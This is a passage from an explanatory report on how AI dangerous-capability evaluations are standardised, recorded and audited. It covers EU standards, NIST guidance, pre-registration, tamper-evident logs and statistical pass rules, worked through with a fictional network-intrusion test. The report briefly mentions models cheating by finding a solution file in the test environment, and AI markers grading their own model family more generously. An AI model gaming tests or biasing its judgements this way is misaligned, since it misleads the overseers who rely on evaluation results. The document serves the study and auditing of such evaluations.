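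The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can still rebut it with evidence. The AI Act extends it to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, but developers do not gain it by following the Code of Practice.

This gives the people who write the standard a lot of influence. Suppose a harmonised standard for network-intrusion tests required ten attempts at each task. If a developer gave its model ten attempts, the AI Office would have to show why ten wasn't enough. The same presumption would apply to a much weaker test if the committee had settled on one attempt.

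CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025, when their target was the last quarter of 2026, they adopted emergency measures, one of which lets a draft skip the usual second vote and go straight to publication after a successful public enquiry. The first draft, prEN 18286 on quality management, went to public enquiry that month. The presumption of conformity starts only when a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, not when CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

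The delay matters most to makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because the Commission's request covered those systems. It did not ask for standards on evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so even if JTC 21 finished everything on its list, the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 refers to would still be missing. The Commission could make another request, or write "common specifications" itself, which the Act allows when standards are late or inadequate.

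### Certifying a company, a test or a laboratory

Companies often advertise that they comply with "the ISO standard for AI", usually meaning ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in 2023. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Outside certification bodies check whether organisations meet these requirements and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

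A 42001 certificate applies to an organisation, within a stated scope, and a customer can learn very little from it about how a model behaves. One certified developer might decide through its risk process that a model may solve 20% of the intrusion tasks before it needs more safeguards, while another sets the limit at 5%. If both have well-documented decisions, trained staff and regular reviews, the auditor can properly certify both. The certificate would look the same whether the model had solved 14 tasks or 90, provided the company followed its process. Anthropic announced that it had obtained a 42001 certificate in January 2025, but nobody could use it to predict how Claude would respond to a request for help with a cyberattack.

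The certificate still has some value. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the process as well as the product, because some problems, such as deliberately corrupted training data, may not be detectable in the finished model. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors cannot judge safety from the end product alone. But their process audit would cover data collection, training and monitoring after release in much more detail than a general management certificate requires.

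Test-method standards are closer to what an evaluator does. The ISO/IEC 42119 series adapts established software-testing standards to AI. Its overview part, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, was published in 2025 as a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or the committee is not ready for a full standard. Other parts cover red teaming and verification and validation. The series describes ways of testing but leaves the tasks and limits to the user, so it does not give a regulator a ready-made test for network intrusion.

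ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, covers their impartiality, staff, equipment, validation of methods and treatment of measurement uncertainty. Laboratories are accredited for particular kinds of test, so accreditation means little without a defined method. There is a method for measuring carbon monoxide in a boiler's flue gas, but an AI evaluator with excellent staff and records could still struggle to say which recognised method it should be accredited for.

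### The nine practices in NIST AI 800-2

The most detailed American attempt at a method is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft offers voluntary guidance to technical staff at developers, companies that deploy AI, and outside evaluators. It covers tests that software can score, and NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective.

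Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses most of the practices by number, and the NAAIMES document expands on many of them:

- Practice 1.1 is to define the objectives. NIST notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. The fictional developer wants to know how much a determined intruder could get out of the model, so an average over single attempts would not answer its question.
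- Practice 1.2 is to select benchmarks that meet those objectives. NAAIMES tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, and to consider whether they are too easy or too hard and whether the model may have seen them in training.
- Practice 2.1 is to design the protocol, taking into account comparability, resemblance to real conditions, cost and "performance optimization". These can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes scores easier to compare, but the prompt may suit one model badly. NAAIMES's answer is to mark all outputs in the same way and let the purpose of the evaluation decide how much the prompts may vary.
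- Practice 2.2 is to write the evaluation code. NAAIMES recommends giving each version a number, so that people can trace a result back to the exact test that produced it.
- Practice 2.3 is to run the evaluation and track the results. NAAIMES wants each run labelled as debugging, development or final. Without labels, an outsider can't tell whether the 14 came from the only full run or the most convenient one.
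- Practice 2.4 is to debug. Evaluators should look for crashes, refusals, wrong answer keys and models that cheat, for example by finding a solution file in the test environment.
- Practice 3.1 is to analyse the results statistically. NIST distinguishes variation in the model's answers to the same task from variation due to the choice of tasks. It also warns that the analysis may miss the effects of prompt format and the test environment.
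- Practice 3.2 is to share details and data. NIST suggests considering item-level results as well as totals, and describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.
- Practice 3.3 is to report qualified claims. "The model solved 14 of these 100 tasks with these tools" would be acceptable, but "the model cannot break into networks" would not.

NIST's AI 800-3 goes further into the statistics. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate question difficulty and AI model ability together. NIST applied this method to 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

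AI 800-2 would make a good checklist for an auditor but a poor basis for a certificate, because two competent evaluators could follow all nine practices, make different choices about attempts, tools and tasks, and get different scores for the same model. That flexibility is sensible in guidance, but a standard that had to support a legal finding would need to narrow the choices for each type of test.

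The Princeton researchers want NIST to pay more attention to reliability. They evaluated 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily, although they call their findings preliminary. They mainly object that NIST's protocol treats the number of trials per task mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran every task five times and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

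Repeated runs matter a great deal for the fictional developer because they show whether the model solves the same tasks each time. Suppose it solves 14 of the 100 tasks in each of five runs, so any single run gives the same score. If it solves the same 14 each time, it probably can't do the other 86. If it solves a completely different 14 each time, it has solved 70 tasks at least once, and the developer should worry much more about an intruder who can keep trying.

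Civil rights and civil society groups praised the draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped to see it strengthened and expanded. In July 2026 NAAIMES was still citing the January draft. NIST has meanwhile moved on to other types of test. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about studies of how much AI improves what people can do, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

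### The American centre and the international network

AI 800-2 came from a centre within NIST that has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). It became CAISSI after the president ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The title of the November draft uses "SI" for the same reason.

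According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre develops guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It does not issue consensus standards itself, but its experience of testing frontier models gives it good material for them. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Other countries' delegates have reason to read its drafts with those aims in mind, even if the methods are good.

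CAISSI's independence from the White House is also in doubt. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October 2026 report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials there after coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

NIST also has an AI consortium of outside organisations, with task groups on subjects such as testing and evaluation. It had about 280 members when NIST renamed it in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* says that NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is hard to tell how much the members have contributed to the drafts.

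NAAIMES, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, can help several governments adopt similar methods before a formal standard exists. Its July document is for third-party evaluators and focuses on existing automated tests. It excludes most tests of agents (models that use tools and work through many steps), tests of safeguards, studies of human uplift, and the interpretation of results. It would not cover most of the fictional network-intrusion test, or the decision about whether 14 is low enough.

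Even agreeing on vocabulary takes work. The network uses the term "capability elicitation", while its American member uses "performance optimization" in its draft. NIST lists agreement on basic terms as one purpose of AI standards, since evaluators can't easily combine their methods without it.

### Whether to fix the criteria now

Manheim and colleagues think the rush to write AI audit standards is "actively harmful". Committees are producing inconsistent documents that soon go out of date, and nobody is responsible for deciding when a newer one replaces an older one. They point out that within a year ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained image understanding and image generation. AutoGPT, a 2023 program that set a chatbot to work on multi-step plans, created a use that earlier tests had not covered. A model's risk can change even if the model doesn't, for example when better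 biological design tools become available to use with it.

They also worry about fixed limits. If the law allows a score of 20 and staying below it costs money, developers have a reason to get as close to 20 as they can.

One proposed solution is a standing audit standards board for AI, similar to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules and issues guidance when new questions come up. The AI board would include developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by the technology. It would rely on broad principles, with some minimum rules, and set up working groups for fields such as medicine. Under the proposal, auditors would report failures even when the developer has fixed them, and any confidentiality agreement between auditor and developer would be public. The proposal comes with the caveat that a board would not by itself prevent industry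 from capturing the process.

The case for stable criteria is that an auditor has to compare evidence with something, and the developer has to know what it is before the test. Regulators cannot fairly punish a company for missing a requirement that changed last week. Stable tests also make it possible to compare this year's model with last year's. Principles can also be too loose. If a board said only "try as hard as a realistic attacker would", the fictional developer might claim that one attempt was enough, which it could not do under a rule requiring ten.

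Different parts of a test go out of date at different speeds. The rule that test data must be kept separate from training data has stayed valid through several generations of AI, but a set of 100 intrusion tasks may be useless within a year. It would make sense to put the procedure in a consensus standard, which changes slowly, and let a board update the tasks, the number of attempts and the limits on announced dates. The auditor would then apply the version in force on the day of the test. FASB already handles changes to accounting rules in roughly this way, giving each one an effective date.

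### Tests that stay secret and in use

Such a board would still need a secure place to keep its tests, since developers could train their models on any it published. Chadda and colleagues propose an "evaluation authority", a trusted organisation that maintains secured tests and runs them on one product after another. Developers submit a model, the authority runs it on data they never see, and they receive a report with only the overall results. The authority can add tests as new kinds of failure emerge.

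Their case study is named-entity recognition, the task of picking out names in a text, such as those of people, places and products. IQT Labs, a nonprofit research group linked to the US intelligence community, had spent several months auditing RoBERTa, a widely used language model, and some of its variants. People downloaded those models about 27 million times in one month in 2023, so auditing each new variant by hand was impractical. The researchers turned part of the audit into an automatic test of whether a model recognises people's names that are common in one language as well as those common in another. They then ran the test on three publicly available models and wrote a report comparing them.

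The study tests name recognition because failures to recognise names may have contributed to real incidents. Facebook failed to flag propaganda for the terrorist group al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili, and it wrongly flagged the name of Plymouth Hoe, an English landmark, as offensive. The study describes this explanation as speculative, because only Meta knows how its system works. It shows that an audit can become a reusable test, but not that the test would have prevented either incident.

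The prototype also had no pass mark. Chadda and colleagues thought a threshold for "good enough" would be too difficult to defend, and hoped that public comparisons would push companies to compete on safety. A regulator would have to set a threshold before using the test as a requirement.

Secrecy also makes it harder for auditors to find errors in a test. The Princeton researchers found marking errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that made some AI agents look overconfident when they were right. People found those errors because they could inspect the benchmark. If a protected test had a wrong answer key, the developer would see only a bad score and couldn't prove that the test was at fault. An evaluation authority would therefore need an independent reviewer with access to the hidden data, and a way for developers to appeal. Each overall score also reveals a little about the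 hidden test, so the authority would have to limit how often a company could submit slightly different versions of the same model.

NIST began a similar program in July 2026. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes voluntary testing of models on hidden data in a secure environment. The initial tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. An evaluation authority for network intrusion would be harder to set up, partly because frontier developers would have to let an outside body run their most valuable models on tasks the developers could not see.

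## The record an evaluation must leave

An auditor usually arrives months after a test has finished and may never run the model, so how much they can check depends on what people kept from the test.

The fictional developer announced that its model was "below the threshold" because it had solved 14 of 100 network-intrusion tasks and the limit was 20%. To check that claim, an auditor has to trace it back to the individual runs. Each step needs its own record, and the records are spread among several people, some of whom may have changed jobs.

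### From the verdict back to the runs

| Link | What to keep | Who keeps it | What an auditor cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording, its date and the model it covers | Developer | Whether the evidence concerns the same model as the announcement |
| Criterion | The 20% limit, the reason for it, and every earlier version with dates | Developer | Whether someone moved the limit after seeing the score |
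| Protocol | The plan for attempts, time limits, tools and stopping | Evaluator | Whether the plan came before the test |
| Task set | All 100 tasks and answers, with a version number | Evaluator, or the owner of the tasks | Whether someone swapped or edited tasks |
| Model | The checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), its settings and active safeguards | Developer | Whether customers get the model that took the test |
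| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, fine-tuning and hours spent, including approaches that failed | Evaluator | Whether a low score means a weak model or a weak effort |
| Run logs | A full transcript of every attempt, including crashed and abandoned ones | Evaluator, with a second trace on the developer's servers | Whether the 14 came from the only run |
| Scoring | Marking rules, individual marks, and who or what gave them | Evaluator | Whether the model really solved 14 tasks |
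| Exclusions | Every dropped task or run, with the reason and the time | Evaluator | Whether someone dropped inconvenient successes |
| Analysis | The code that turns marks into a percentage and an estimate of its uncertainty | Evaluator | Whether the marks produce the published figure |
| Sign-off | Who approved the verdict, what they had read, and who disagreed | Developer | Who answers for the verdict |

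No single party holds the full record of an evaluation. An outside evaluator who queries a model over the internet can identify it only by name, and the developer could change the model behind that name without telling anyone. The evaluator therefore relies on the developer to identify the checkpoint, and the developer relies on the evaluator for the transcripts. Their contract should specify which records each of them keeps.

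The record should state the limits of the claim as well as the evidence for it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators have to describe the context of their measurements well enough for readers to judge how far the results apply elsewhere. For example, "below the threshold on these 100 tasks, with one attempt each and safeguards on" would tell readers much more than "below the threshold" alone, which gives no such context.

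In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed advice on several links. They want developers to list the safeguards that were active and to say whether they tested the version they released and, if not, to estimate the difference. If the fictional developer left its safeguards on, the model may have refused tasks it could have solved, in which case an intruder who got around the safeguards would see more than 14 successes.

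Marking can also change the verdict. If a strict marker rejected six correct solutions because they used an unusual method, the true total is 20 and the model needs added safeguards. Evaluators often have another AI model do the marking. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to name that model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its marking with that of human experts. They cite research in which automated markers recognised models from their own family and marked them more generously.

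Exclusions are easy to overlook. If the test software crashes on 30 of 100 tasks and the evaluator counts every crash as a failure, a model that solves 14 of the other 70 scores 14% instead of 20%. An auditor without the crash records would see 14 out of 100 and have no reason to look further.

### Fixing the plan before the result

A developer that has already seen a score of 14 can easily think of reasons why one attempt per task was enough. Pre-registration makes this harder, because the evaluator writes down the question, method and analysis before collecting any data, and deposits the document in a repository that records the date. Most countries require something similar for clinical trials, because drug companies often hid trials that showed a drug didn't work or had side effects.

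*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, turned the idea into a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. Evaluators set their goals, choose their methods and write a project plan, which they register before collecting any data. Then they collect the data, analyse it and write a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Two of the ten authors work at the EU's AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

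Under the fictional developer's registration, the evaluator might make ten attempts per task, count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and repeat crashed runs. Suppose the software then breaks permanently on 12 tasks and the evaluator drops them. The protocol allows this if the evaluator discloses and explains it in the final report, which an auditor can compare with the registration. Carro and colleagues use this allowance to answer the objection that registration prevents exploration, since evaluators can still explore and readers can tell which analyses they planned.

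Registration can be private, which suits dangerous-capability tests but weakens the safeguard. A developer could register five plans and show the auditor only the one that fits its result. It could also run the test first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that public registration discourages registering late, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan and an evaluator who has already finished can't make them. A private registry would need an outside keeper who can tell the auditor how many plans the developer registered.

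An evaluation plan has to be registered before data collection begins, not just before publication. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, follows good practice by registering its rules for missing values in advance and listing its deviations from the plan in a separate section. It also reports that its registration is time-stamped earlier than its preprint. This doesn't prove that the plan came before the results, so an auditor would also want the date of the first run.

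### Keeping the record intact

Version control software stores every change to a file along with its author and date. If the evaluator keeps the tasks, prompts and marking code in it, an auditor can retrieve them as they stood on the day of the test. However, an administrator can usually rewrite the history, so a cautious evaluator also keeps tamper-evident logs.

Tamper-evident logs rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short code. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code. The evaluator can include the code of the previous log entry in each new one. Then, if someone deletes the transcript of run 37, the later codes will no longer match. The evaluator could still recalculate the whole series, so someone outside the team needs a copy of the latest code, preferably from each day of testing.

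*PROMPT* (2026), a protocol for testing the prompts of clinical AI systems, has many of these parts. Evaluators lock the prompts, test items, correct answers, random seeds and decision rules before they call the model. The author deposited these materials in a public archive with the response logs, analysis scripts and SHA-256 hashes.

A hash can prove that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the file was complete or truthful. If an evaluator ran the intrusion test on a spare machine and never logged it, the auditor would find no mismatched hash. The auditor would do better to check the developer's server or billing records, which may show when and how often someone called the model.

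An auditor also needs to know the chain of custody for the tasks, the model and the logs, meaning everyone who has held them. Anyone who could open the answer key could have passed it to the people training the model, so the auditor would want a list of everyone who had access to the key and the dates when they had it.

The law partly determines how long these records must be kept. EU law requires a boiler manufacturer to keep its technical documents for ten years after the boiler goes on sale, and the AI Act sets the same period for the documents of high-risk systems. California's legislation on auditors also uses ten years. But the AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for only six months at minimum. Although those logs come from systems in use rather than from tests, an evaluator who kept reports for ten years and transcripts for six months would delete the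 transcripts years before the reports they support.

Transcripts alone may not be enough to repeat a test. If the developer deletes the checkpoint, nobody can run the tasks on it again, and if a commercial model did the marking and its owner has since withdrawn it, nobody can reproduce the marks. Evaluators should keep the marking model's individual judgements, and developers should keep the tested checkpoint for at least as long as they rely on claims based on the test.

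### Tests too dangerous or too secret to publish

Some test material should not be public. Intrusion tasks have to stay out of training data, and questions about enhancing a pathogen could serve almost as instructions for doing it. An auditor still has to see this material, or at least learn from someone trustworthy what it contains.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent party such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the report. A developer that does this loses no marks under STREAM. The standard also includes an invented example of a redacted question. The pathogen and the method are blacked out, but readers can still see that the question requires genetic targets, step-by-step laboratory procedures and a way to verify success, and that it is at the 54th percentile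 for difficulty.

The developer can also publish a hash of its secret task file on the day of the test. Later, the auditor views the file in a secure room and calculates its hash, and a match means that it is the same file. For a large file, the hash reveals practically nothing about the contents. The independent party could also keep a sealed copy, which would protect against accidental loss as well as editing.

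The statement is the weak point, because a hurried reader could mistake "We have received the details" for "we read all the tasks and think they match the threat". The statement should therefore say what the outside party examined and for how long.

### Four ways to write it down

Researchers have proposed several schemes for reporting all this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an audit, such as who did it and who paid. It draws on 25 papers and interviews with ten experts. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers public results and links each score to a particular part of a particular test. For example, the software links a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to accuracy on one portion of a 500-question version.

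PREP-Eval and STREAM are the other two. They differ most in when people fill them in.

| Field | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | PREP-Eval | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | With the audit report | After publication, mostly by software | Before the test, then again at the end | When the developer writes its model report |
| Purpose | Goal and scope | Goals and the ability the test measures | Project purpose and technical objectives | The type of attacker, route to harm and capability of concern |
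| Criterion | How to interpret scores, with reasons | Pre-registration, through a linked system | Success criteria in the registered plan | Scores that would rule a capability in or out, and whether staff set them beforehand |
| Tasks | Left to guidance for each type of test | Task types, subsets and contamination | Choice of methods, with reasons | Number, format and one example |
| Model and elicitation | Level of access, and whether safeguards were on | Prompt template and generation settings | Target of the evaluation and experimental set-up | Exact version, safeguards and elicitation methods |
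| Scoring | Part of the general set-up | Scoring rule and validation | Planned analysis and estimates | Markers, marking process and level of agreement |
| Deviations | Not among its six features | Adaptations and differences between runs | Every departure from the plan, with an explanation | Changes to a benchmark's recommended method |
| Evaluator | Expertise, background, selection, pay, time and resources | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | Inventory of resources | Qualifications and affiliations of the markers |
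| Expiry | Conditions that make the finding obsolete | Whether the model or benchmark is still in use | Next steps, including further tests | Predictions of near-term performance |

A PREP-Eval registration would show an auditor of the fictional developer that a limit had moved. A STREAM report would show how hard the evaluators tried, and an Audit Card would show that they had only four days. The auditor might find through Evaluation Cards that another group had tested the same model and got a result of 23.

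None of the four stores the full evidence, although Evaluation Cards draw on a community repository that holds some results for individual test items. The four are also less varied than you might expect from their names. Anka Reuel of Stanford worked on Audit Cards, Evaluation Cards and PREP-Eval. That should make the three easier to combine, but it also gives one group's ideas about good records a lot of influence.

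### What real reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria compared, and none met the other seven. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Individual tests were documented less fully than the total of 16 suggests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

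OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, but omitted the question format. The models had to choose one correct answer per question, which is easier than finding all of them. When SecureBio, which designed the test, ran both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. The omission is a reason to record the format but not evidence of bad faith, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when the o3 report came out.

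Reed and colleagues assessed only three reports, all from spring 2025, and picked companies that were already unusually open. Reed and both colleagues also helped write STREAM. They tried to limit their own bias by having two people assess most tests independently and by sending the results to the companies for comment.

Staufer and colleagues scored each component of 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale of 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports scored reasonably well on what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on the access and resources evaluators had (0.35) and on how they were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three of the 20 contained any information on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and none contained any on what would make its findings obsolete.

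Part of that gap comes from the sample, since many of the 20 documents are developers' own model cards, and readers already know that a company's employees work for the company. The access score is harder to excuse, because it was also 0 for two of the three reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The rules also gave evaluators little encouragement. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked, eight required or recommended reporting on the integrity of the process, and only two on access.

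In the largest count, Reuel and colleagues ran their software over about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outside groups had both reported results, the outside groups had given 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The typical benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the items on the researchers' list.

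These figures measure what the software could find in public sources. A developer might have perfect logs in its own storage, where an auditor could examine them. Another of the study's results worries me more for other readers of the scores than for auditors. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

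### Trying out an assurance framework

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for outsiders who want to look behind such reports. They use the accounting term "assurance" because the procedure covers the process as well as the result, and because it is supposed to help the organisation improve. It has four components:

- a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build a system to monitoring it in use
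- an interview script for each role, including end users and affected communities
- a "maturity matrix" that rates every stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for process and outcomes
- a report template that ends in one of four grades

The lowest grade means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. This is useful because if a company withholds the logs, the assessor can report that in the grade itself.

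The team tried the procedure on two systems. The first tagged documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The team interviewed four employees for the first and seven people for the second. Six experts in auditing and governance also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation.

The interviews did reveal problems. The document tool's designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and nobody had properly consulted its intended users. An end user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected applicants but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost staff, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. One interviewee struggled to remember work done long before. Evaluators without good notes would have the same difficulty.

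Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and it is a weak test of the framework. They collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they tried out the interviews but not the part that examines evidence. They also used interviews about the first system to design the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to that same system. One expert thought the framework suited general-purpose AI less well, and another couldn't imagine any former employer agreeing to third-party assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which has a commercial interest in assurance, was among the sponsors.

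### What records cost, and what they can't replace

A small evaluator could reasonably object that it has no time to keep such a record. SecureBio had four days with the Astra model, and Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol can be counterproductive on very short timelines. Staufer and colleagues similarly worry that writing the report leaves small organisations less time for testing.

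Reading an evaluation's transcripts takes far more effort than storing them. If the fictional evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and each transcript takes up a megabyte, the whole record is about one gigabyte. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about four weeks to read all 1,000. Evaluators therefore save the most time by automating the logging and having people read only a sample.

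If time is short, evaluators should prioritize the records nobody can recreate later, which are the raw transcripts, the checkpoint's identity, the dated criterion and the list of exclusions. It is useful to justify the choice of tasks in advance, but a late justification is better than none if it is honestly dated. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to the STREAM criteria and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. Large developers could also pay for the record-keeping they require of small evaluators.

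The more serious objection is that good paperwork can replace good judgement. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report can meet every criterion even if the underlying test is badly flawed. Under the Audit Cards scoring, a report that states it had no review, and justifies this, gets full marks for review. Kim and colleagues warn that organisations may use assurance for "performative compliance". The fictional developer's one-attempt test, which would pass an audit against the developer's own framework, could also have a flawless record.

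Leaving out the records would only make bad judgement harder to find, though. STREAM tries to discourage empty answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. This improves the form, but the answers still don't show whether the tasks resemble a real break-in. To check that, an auditor could pick 20 failed attempts at random from the logs and ask an intrusion specialist how close the model came to succeeding, and whether a second attempt or a better tool would have been enough.

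## From a score to a verdict

An auditor with complete records can confirm that the fictional developer's model solved 14 of 100 network-intrusion tasks. The developer went further and announced that the model is below a limit of 20%. Researchers rarely need to compare a score with a fixed limit. They mostly want to know which of two models did better on the same tasks. An error that takes five points off both scores doesn't change that order, but it can put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

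### How a laboratory decides on a pass

Testing laboratories have long dealt with this, since every instrument is slightly off. Suppose a boiler's flue gas may contain at most 100 units of carbon monoxide and the meter reads 98, give or take 5. The true value could easily be 102, so it is unclear whether the boiler should pass.

Under the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025, whether a result counts as a pass depends on a decision rule, which sets out how to account for measurement uncertainty when stating that something meets a requirement. A laboratory that reports a pass or fail must define its rule, apply it and tell the customer what it is, as DDN Management Solutions' *Decision Rule Choices* explains.

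ILAC, the global association of the bodies that accredit laboratories, publishes *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) to help laboratories choose a rule. A talk published by Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission reproduces its main terms. The tolerance limit is the limit in the requirement, here 100. The acceptance limit is the highest reading the laboratory will pass, say 95. The guard band is the gap between them, and its width scales with the uncertainty of the measurement, according to the *guard band* entry in the dictionary of IUPAC, the international chemistry union. With a guard band of 5, the boiler that read 98 fails.

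A laboratory can also skip the guard band and pass anything that reads below 100, a rule called simple acceptance or "shared risk". TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, puts the chance of a wrong pass at up to 50% when the reading is at or very near the limit. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, has an appendix on the problem with rules that ignore uncertainty.

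The fictional developer used simple acceptance without telling anyone. Suppose a model's true success rate on tasks like these is 20%. On a random set of 100, it would solve 19 or fewer about 46% of the time, so the developer's rule would clear this model, which needs safeguards, nearly as often as it flagged it. ILAC does not prescribe one rule for all tests, so the developer may choose its own, but it has to choose before it sees the score.

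### What 14 out of 100 can support

The developer first has to decide what the 20% is a percentage of. People worry about the break-ins that the 100 tasks stand for, and for that purpose the tasks are a sample, so the score has sampling error. The framework refers to a fixed set of tasks, however, so the developer could fairly argue that the model solved 14 of that set and sampling error doesn't apply.

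A sensible rule would then be to pass the model only if the highest plausible success rate is under 20%. One way to calculate that rate is the Wilson bound, named after the American statistician Edwin Wilson. The one-sided version suits this case because the developer only has to rule out a rate that is too high:

U = [p + z²/2n + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the bounds they calculated would be at or above the true rate. For 14 of 100, the part in square brackets is 0.2122 and the divisor is 1.0271. The bound is about 20.7%, so the claim fails.

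A quicker calculation gives the same verdict. If the true rate were exactly 20%, scores on 100 tasks would scatter around 20 with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 4 points. A score of 14 is 6 points below the limit, or 1.5 standard deviations, which is less than the 1.645 the rule requires. A score of 13 would pass, with a bound of 19.5%. On 100 tasks, the acceptance limit is therefore 13 and the guard band is 7 points.

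The developer could reasonably call this harsh. Failing means only that the test has not shown the model to be under the limit, not that the model is over it. A model with a true rate of 14% would fail this test more than half the time. The remedy is a bigger test. With 400 tasks, the standard deviation halves to 2 points, and a score of 56 (again 14%) is 3 standard deviations below the limit. The bound drops to about 17.1%, and the claim holds. A model with a true rate of 14% would now fail only about 7% of the time.

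### Tasks that come in families

Writing 400 good intrusion tasks takes a lot of work. It takes less to build 40 different networks and make ten variations of each, changing the passwords, file names and software versions. But a model that can break into one variation can probably break into several of the other nine, so an evaluator learns less from those ten results than from ten unrelated tasks.

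Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 400 tasks are therefore as informative as 400 / 3.7, or about 108, independent tasks, which is only about eight more than the developer had before writing the extra 300. The bound on a score of 14% is then about 20.4%, and the claim fails again.

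| Test | Score | Worth how many independent tasks | 95% upper bound | Shown to be below 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 100, unrelated tasks | 14% | 100 | 20.7% | No |
| 56 of 400, unrelated tasks | 14% | 400 | 17.1% | Yes |
| 56 of 400, in 40 families of ten | 14% | 108 | 20.4% | No |
| 21 of 100, after better elicitation | 21% | 100 | 28.4% | No |
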